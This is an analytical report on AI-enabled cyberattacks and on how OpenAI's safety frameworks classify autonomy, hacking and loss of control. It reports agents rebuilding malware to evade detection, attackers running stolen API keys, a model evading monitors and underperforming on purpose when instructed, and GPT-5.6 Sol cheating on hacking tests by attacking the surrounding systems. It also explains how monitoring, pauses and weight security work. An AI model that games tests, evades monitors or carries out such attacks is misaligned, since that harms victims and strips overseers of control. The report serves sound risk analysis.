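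The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The tasks they used Claude for changed much less. The use of Claude to look for accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year.

A moderate change in typical behaviour can push many accounts over a fixed line. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average would have to rise by only about 0.6 standard deviations for the share above the line to grow from 33% to 56%. If the standard deviation were ten points out of 100, an invented figure, the average would have to rise by about six points.

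Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. The odds that a banned account was medium risk or higher went from about 0.5 to about 1.3 in six months. For detection alone to explain this, Anthropic would have to have become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to the rest. That would be a big change in such a short time, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

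### Why counting techniques missed GTG-1002

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Security teams often judge attackers by how many techniques they use, because a wide range once required a skilled and well-staffed group.

The number of techniques no longer shows much about skill either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other.

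Counting ATT&CK techniques doesn't measure delegation, because ATT&CK records what an attacker did but not who decided to do it. Suppose two attackers each use ten techniques. One asks Claude about each technique in turn and types the commands. The other gives an agent a single instruction, and the agent works through all ten, choosing each step based on the last. Both attackers get a count of ten, though the second has delegated far more. ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that chooses its own next step. Similarly, counting the separate hacking puzzles a model solves doesn't show whether it can chain steps together.

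A better measure of delegation would be

steps per intervention = steps the agent completed / times a person stepped in.

An operation of 30 steps with 30 human interventions averages one step per intervention, and the same operation with five interventions averages six. The longest run of steps without human intervention would also be worth reporting, because an average can hide one long run among many short ones. Anthropic could estimate both from its own logs.

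One of the three parts of GTG-1002's perfect score is the model's contribution to the harm, which Anthropic had already judged to be exceptional. The score therefore isn't independent proof that chaining steps together makes an attacker dangerous.

Anthropic expects the scaffold an attacker builds to remain a sign of risk for longer than the techniques the attacker uses. But the scaffold may also become a less useful sign. By September 2026, the company was warning that anyone could download public attack frameworks that provided much of what GTG-1002's operators had needed to build.

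### Agents that kept working

In its September report, Anthropic described operations it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. GTG-20006, a group Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, ran one of them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including government ministries, embassies and drone makers.

GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. The human operator intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Other automated jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement.

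GTG-1002 had provided little evidence of this kind of persistence. When defenders learn to recognise a tool, the attacker's programmers usually have to spend time replacing it. Agents that can replace it themselves save much of that labour. Anthropic said that attackers could "at least in theory" now get around detections faster than defenders produce them. It gave no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often it worked, so the labour saved is uncertain.

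GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, also had agents that worked while their owners were away, whereas GTG-1002's operators had mostly kept office hours. GTG-10007's agents searched security software and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of these projects produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another 13 agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule. Time-horizon tests are supposed to predict long unattended runs like these, although much of the collecting was probably easy work that went on for a long time.

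### Attackers who stole their AI access

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Anthropic found several people it suspected of being affiliates. One of them broke into a software provider and then took login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work". The suspected affiliates often didn't understand the networks they had broken into, and they left the details to the AI.

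Some of the affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI company's models. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. With a stolen key, somebody else pays for the agent's work, and the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

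Underground shops resell AI access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). At those prices, the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allows for a range attempt would cost $10 to $2,500. UK AISI paid about $85 for a run with Claude Opus 4.6, so buyers who pay the highest prices probably want anonymity or models without safeguards.

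For a funder concerned only with misuse, testing whether an agent can find stolen keys to AI models and switch to them looks more useful than testing whether it can copy itself, because it would be closer to current crime. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had already automated the switch. A stolen key gives a criminal a much better model than most hijacked machines could run, with no large files to move, but the AI company or the key's owner can cancel the key.

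### What people kept for themselves

Anthropic wrote that a "majority of the operations described in this report" used AI to carry out attacks directly or to coordinate them. The company chose which cases to describe and called them notable, not typical, so this majority can't be used to estimate how often attackers in general use AI this way. In the 832-account study, whose period partly overlapped with the report's, most people used Claude for preparation.

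Even in the notable cases, people chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. This fits METR's finding that agents do much worse at tasks that depend on judgment. But people may also keep these decisions because they care about them. A spy who let an agent choose the targets would be giving up the purpose of the operation, even if the agent had good judgment.

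Anthropic also warned that autonomy and harm are separate. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it described. Autonomy mostly makes each attack cheaper and lets attackers run more of them, while the damage from a single attack depends on the victim and on what the attacker does after breaking in. An autonomy score can therefore help a funder estimate the number of attacks, but not how bad the worst one will be.

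### More modest accounts from other companies

OpenAI saw less change a year earlier. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. The people it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing workflows, not designing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one case in which Russian-speaking criminals wanted help writing and refining malware, much like most of the accounts in Anthropic's study.

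Microsoft's recent reports also describe AI as an accelerator. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) covers the group Storm-0940, which attacked the IT company ConnectWise and, through it, its customers. The group used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework made for legitimate security testing. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most attempts failed, but that the group quickly gained lasting, high-level access at many organisations.

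It is hard to tell how much the agents contributed to this. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the campaign included more than 151,000 automated password guesses, all of which failed. Login details that the group had already stolen from ConnectWise worked far better. The security firm Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers in almost 1,000 customers' systems, with successful sign-ins in more than 300. Conventional software could have done this part, since the attackers went through the customers in sorted order a few seconds apart, which looked to Huntress like "a script working from a target list".

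Other groups have since adopted the same framework. In November, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) described a criminal group that had been using ARTEX against financial companies since October. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that it said had used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows". According to Help Net Security, the FBI issued an alert on 13 November saying that ARTEX had been used against government, healthcare, energy and other organisations since at least August.

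These accounts conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. OpenAI and Microsoft mostly addressed whether AI let attackers do anything new, and Anthropic agrees that none of its September cases depended on a wholly new technique. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, likewise says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and in greater numbers. Delegation concerns who does the work, and an agent can take over a great deal of it even when the techniques are ordinary.

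### Google's four reports in 2026

Google published comparable reports through the year, which give some idea of the trend. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, Google was describing a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

In September, Google still hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). But Google had seen a suspected criminal use AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

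Ten weeks later, Google reported that attackers had for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement. Its investigators had found an exposed server with a system that studied security updates to popular web software, worked out what each update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A note in one of the system's files described it as a pilot.

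*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as run end-to-end by AI. However, the quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws, not what happens after the break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks three to six months later.

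Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* announces the finding and then promotes the company's AI security products as the answer. As with Anthropic, this commercial interest is a reason to prefer the narrow finding to the headline.

### Whether the field follows the laboratory

The records broadly show the same trend as the tests. While time horizons were doubling every few months and models were beginning to finish cyber ranges, attackers went from asking models for malware to leaving agents to carry out whole stages of an attack.

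The speeds are much harder to compare, because nobody reports the length of the tasks that attackers delegate or how often the agents fail. In one of the few available counts, Google found that disclosed flaws and working exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If UK AISI's cyber horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown about 2.8-fold in the same seven months. But the two needn't grow at the same rate, and defenders also use AI to find flaws, which adds to Google's count.

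The tests match real campaigns more closely on agents' weaknesses. Agents in the AgentCyberRange tests left warning signs and set off decoys, and Google found that attackers' frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. GTG-20006 shows that a patient group can also use agents to stay hidden, so attackers whose agents are easy to detect may partly be choosing speed over stealth.

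False claims of success slowed GTG-1002, and they now take up defenders' time as well. After the developers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Otto reports that most were probably written by AI, and defenders had to check them. An attacker who publishes or sells an agent's unchecked work leaves other people to check it, and the earlier formula for human time per success doesn't include the time they spend.

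### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic's records include only people it caught. Suppose that a share s of all attackers delegate whole stages to agents, and that Anthropic is k times as likely to catch them as it is to catch other attackers. Their share among the banned accounts is then

observed share = ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If the true share is 10%, the observed share is about 18% when k is 2 and about 5% when k is one half. Either value of k is plausible, because thousands of rapid requests attract attention, but attackers can split the work into innocent-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did.

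As a second filter, Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. A long session with an agent probably leaves more detail than a few questions to a chatbot, so the study may overstate how many attackers use agents.

Anthropic's records of banned accounts leave out attackers who use only other companies' models or open-weight ones, and they cover only part of the work of attackers who use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If someone wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the victim's network with an open-weight model, Anthropic's records would show only the preparation. ARTEX works with any AI model, so users banned from one service may just switch to another.

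The records also lack hacking cases involving the strongest models. The cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the people who got past them. Either way, these records can't show what a criminal would achieve with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the first to finish The Last Ones. At least one group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways of getting access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

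## How safety frameworks and laws classify autonomy

AI companies use test results to decide who may use a model and what must happen before its release. Some publish their rules in a safety framework, which links levels of ability to required precautions. Those precautions can depend on how the company classifies an ability. For example, a company could treat an agent that can break into a network without human help as a tool for criminals, and put controls on its users. If the company instead treats the agent as a system that might attack somebody unasked, it could also put controls on its own staff's use.

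OpenAI has reclassified autonomy since 2023, so its frameworks show what difference the choice makes.

### Autonomy as its own category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked autonomy as one of four risks, along with hacking, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracked it because autonomy would let people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to changes and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model would need it to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources.

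| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or finishing a freelance job |
| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself at a profit, steal its own weights, or do AI research with no human help |

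OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. An autonomy score above medium could therefore block a release by itself, even if nobody had identified a crime that the model would make easier.

The levels only loosely matched the concern about misuse, though. An agent that could run a fraud for months but couldn't do novel machine-learning research might have been rated only medium. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the threshold for a high autonomy rating seemed too high.

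OpenAI's 2023 hacking category came closer to measuring delegation. A model reached the medium level if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed. In the earlier example of a 20-hour job that needs two hours of attention per attempt, a model would qualify with any success rate above 20%. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, including the only hacking level defined by the labour a model saves, because they had played no practical part in its decisions.

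### What moved in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the autonomy category into three. Self-improvement remained a tracked risk, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which have no release thresholds of their own.

OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It thought nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how long-range autonomy or replication would lead to severe harm.

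Part of the testing moved to the hacking category. A model now counts as High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or develop exploits for unknown flaws in many critical systems without help. It is hard to test for either level without letting an agent work alone on a long task. The results of a long hacking test can therefore determine whether OpenAI may release a model, but the results of an equally long test of office work can't do so alone.

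OpenAI split replication in a similar way. Its definition covers models that copy themselves on instruction as well as on their own initiative, but it leaves out cases that also use an ability tracked elsewhere. Palisade's agents broke into each machine before installing a copy, so that experiment would count mainly as evidence about hacking. The definition therefore mostly covers replication in which a model rents servers with money it has earned or swindled. The division is fairly sensible for someone concerned only with misuse, since a human attacker can usually pay for the servers.

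The hacking category also covers risks from the model itself. OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. A High rating for hacking therefore requires protections against misuse before release and protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

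By December 2025, OpenAI was treating models' ability to work autonomously for longer as a reason to expect more dangerous hacking. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the score of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High for hacking.

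### Mowshowitz's objection

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz strongly disliked OpenAI's demotion of autonomy and replication. Autonomy was improving fast, and UK AISI had just published RepliBench, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that autonomous replication was close. Under the new rules, OpenAI would act on these abilities only if it could connect them to a particular harm. Mowshowitz considered it hopeless to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail".

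Later events partly support each side. The hacking thresholds did cover the kind of autonomy that has mattered most so far, as OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for being able to attack well-protected systems without guidance. But the break-in at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, where monitoring had not covered every training and testing run that used tools. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and promised to revise the framework. It was still using the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra that September.

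Someone who holds the strict misuse-only view has a separate reason to agree with part of the objection. A fraud ring could delegate months of work that involves no hacking, and none of the tracked categories would cover it, especially now that OpenAI has also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI could reply that such crimes rarely meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to hold back a model, but it doesn't help a funder who also cares about ordinary crime.

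The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework improved its approach to testing safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests with a model's safeguards on and see whether the score fell. A model that refused the testers' requests would look safe, even if a persistent criminal could get around the refusals. Since 2025, OpenAI has aimed to test each safeguard directly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which criticises other parts of the revision, calls the old approach to misuse "deeply confused" and says the new version fixed it.

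### Autonomous crime under two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) responds to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It reflects OpenAI's interpretation of those rules, and a regulator might classify some cases differently.

OpenAI separates "cyber offense" from loss of control. Cyber offense covers large-scale attacks that AI makes possible, for example by making them easier for malicious people to carry out. Loss of control covers the inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

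Heavily delegated crimes can fall under both cyber offence and loss of control. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 directed it throughout, so that case fits cyber offence. If a criminal instead gave one instruction and the agent chose the victims, broke in and set the ransoms, that would be autonomous extortion. OpenAI lists autonomous extortion under loss of control, although the agent would be doing what the criminal wanted. A funder who ignored every test labelled "loss of control" could therefore miss evidence about the most complete form of delegation.

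The label also affects which uses of a model the document covers. OpenAI applies the document to externally released models, but to internal use only in some cases, for risks that a model will get around oversight. Under these rules, OpenAI could leave an agent's skill at attacking other companies unassessed while only OpenAI's staff had access to the agent, unless the company also saw a danger that the agent would evade oversight.

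The threshold for harm is much lower than in the Preparedness Framework. A single incident meets it if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack as costly as NotPetya, at over $10 billion, would exceed that amount about tenfold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's hundreds of billions.

### One range result under two thresholds

GPT-6 Astra took control of UK AISI's Zero Energy network in all 11 runs it finished. The result came out three months after the model's release, but it is useful to ask what it would have triggered under safety frameworks and laws if it had come out before.

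The test would clearly support a High rating under the hacking thresholds. It would also be strong evidence for Critical, because the testers gave the agent only a goal and the agent worked out its own methods. The main doubt is whether a network with no security team was hardened enough to qualify.

The same doubt applied to the evidence OpenAI had at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own researchers had more success with Astra, which broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, because the version it first attacked lacked some defences. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

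To reach the middle of OpenAI's three legal tiers for loss of control, a model must match an expert at complex, sustained work and be able to evade detection reliably, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The Zero Energy result is evidence that the model meets the first requirement, at least for hacking, but is almost no evidence about the second. The same score could therefore be enough for the top hacking tier but not for the middle loss-of-control tier.

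Other tests come closer to measuring the second part. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a test without being caught, it could. When they told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. These experiments measure what the model can do when instructed, so they are also relevant to misuse, because a criminal using a commercial model would want an agent that can hide its purpose from the company.

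The Critical threshold is an odd fit for misuse because it requires an attack "without human intervention". OpenAI acknowledges that people normally guide the agents they use to look for flaws, but it barred its experts from giving Astra any ideas. An expert might do as much damage with an agent that needed an hour of advice, yet that agent could stay below Critical. Requiring no human intervention makes more sense for a model acting without a human accomplice, or for an attacker who wants to run hundreds of copies.

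### Why the responses differ

OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around two dangers, a malicious person using the model and the model taking harmful action without authorisation. A simple calculation shows why one range result leads to different precautions for each. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent attempts it. For malicious users,

successful attacks = A × (1 − f) × s,

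where A is the number of attacks they request and f is the share that safeguards stop. For unauthorised actions,

successful attacks = R × u × (1 − m) × s,

where R is the number of times anyone runs the agent, u is the share of runs in which it starts an attack nobody asked for, and m is the share of those attacks that monitors stop.

A range score is an estimate of s, which appears in both formulas. Suppose, using invented figures, that s is 60%, users request 10,000 attacks, and safeguards stop 99% of them. Sixty attacks would then succeed. If the agent runs a million times, starts an unauthorised attack once in every 100,000 runs, and monitors stop 90% of those attacks, the expected number of successes is 0.6. That number would rise to 60, the same as from misuse, if the agent started an attack once in every 1,000 runs. The strict misuse-only view sets u at zero, so under that view precautions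 that reduce only u or m have no benefit.

| Stage | Response to malicious users | Response to unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses the model | Train it to refuse harmful requests | Test its behaviour before staff can use it |
| During internal use | Guard against malicious employees | Isolate it from the internet and monitor its reasoning and actions |
| After release | Screen users, block harmful requests and ban accounts | Monitor its reasoning and pause suspicious work |
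| Stored weights | Prevent theft | Prevent the model from copying them out |

### Screening the users

User screening can greatly affect what an attacker gets. In OpenAI's tests of writing code to demonstrate security flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for approved defenders, so a criminal who takes over an approved account could gain far more than one who pays for an ordinary account. OpenAI requires stronger login security for individual users with approved access.

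Screening also supports the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have an 83% chance of getting at least one through. But OpenAI measured the refusal rate without the separate monitors that check requests and replies, and it can restrict or ban an account that keeps trying.

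The argument for strict screening would weaken if other companies offered the same ability without screening. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, and that it remains stricter than the competitor. If open-weight models match Astra's hacking ability in 2027, as Britain's NCSC expects, criminals will have less reason to try to get past OpenAI's filters. But a competitor's release would not make OpenAI's own agents safer to run inside the company.

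### Restricting the developer

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent, including in training.

These precautions delayed OpenAI's largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

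The monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. A pause within an hour of an early flag would interrupt even the fastest run on Zero Energy, which took more than five hours. An agent could still do damage before the pause, or avoid being flagged.

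Someone who cares only about misuse would still want an unreleased model to be isolated and monitored, because this would make it harder for a malicious employee to use the model to attack another company. But that person would have no reason to delay staff access until the model passed a test of whether it attacks people without being asked to.

Such tests can also give conflicting results. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra had done worse than earlier OpenAI models in UK AISI's simulations. This conflict matters for setting u, but not for judging what Astra would do for a criminal who asked it to attack.

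Even a Critical rating didn't delay Astra for long. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning. Mowshowitz had concluded in 2025 that OpenAI planned to add safeguards to such models rather than stop releasing them. By November 2026, the section headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed different safeguards for three stages: containment for research; alignment testing and monitoring for internal use; and protection against both misuse and misalignment for public release.

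### Protecting the weights

Both thresholds require secure weights. Anyone who steals them can escape all of OpenAI's safeguards, so f falls to zero. In the invented example, where safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, each of the thief's attacks would be a hundred times as likely to get through. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, OpenAI would also be unable to monitor it, so m would fall to zero as well.

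OpenAI requires strong security when a model is rated High in any of its three tracked categories. For Astra, it added encryption, stricter access controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. The traffic limits can stop a large transfer whether a spy or the model started it. But the two dangers require somewhat different security, because an agent that writes code for the company may already have legitimate access to systems that an outside thief would first have to break into.
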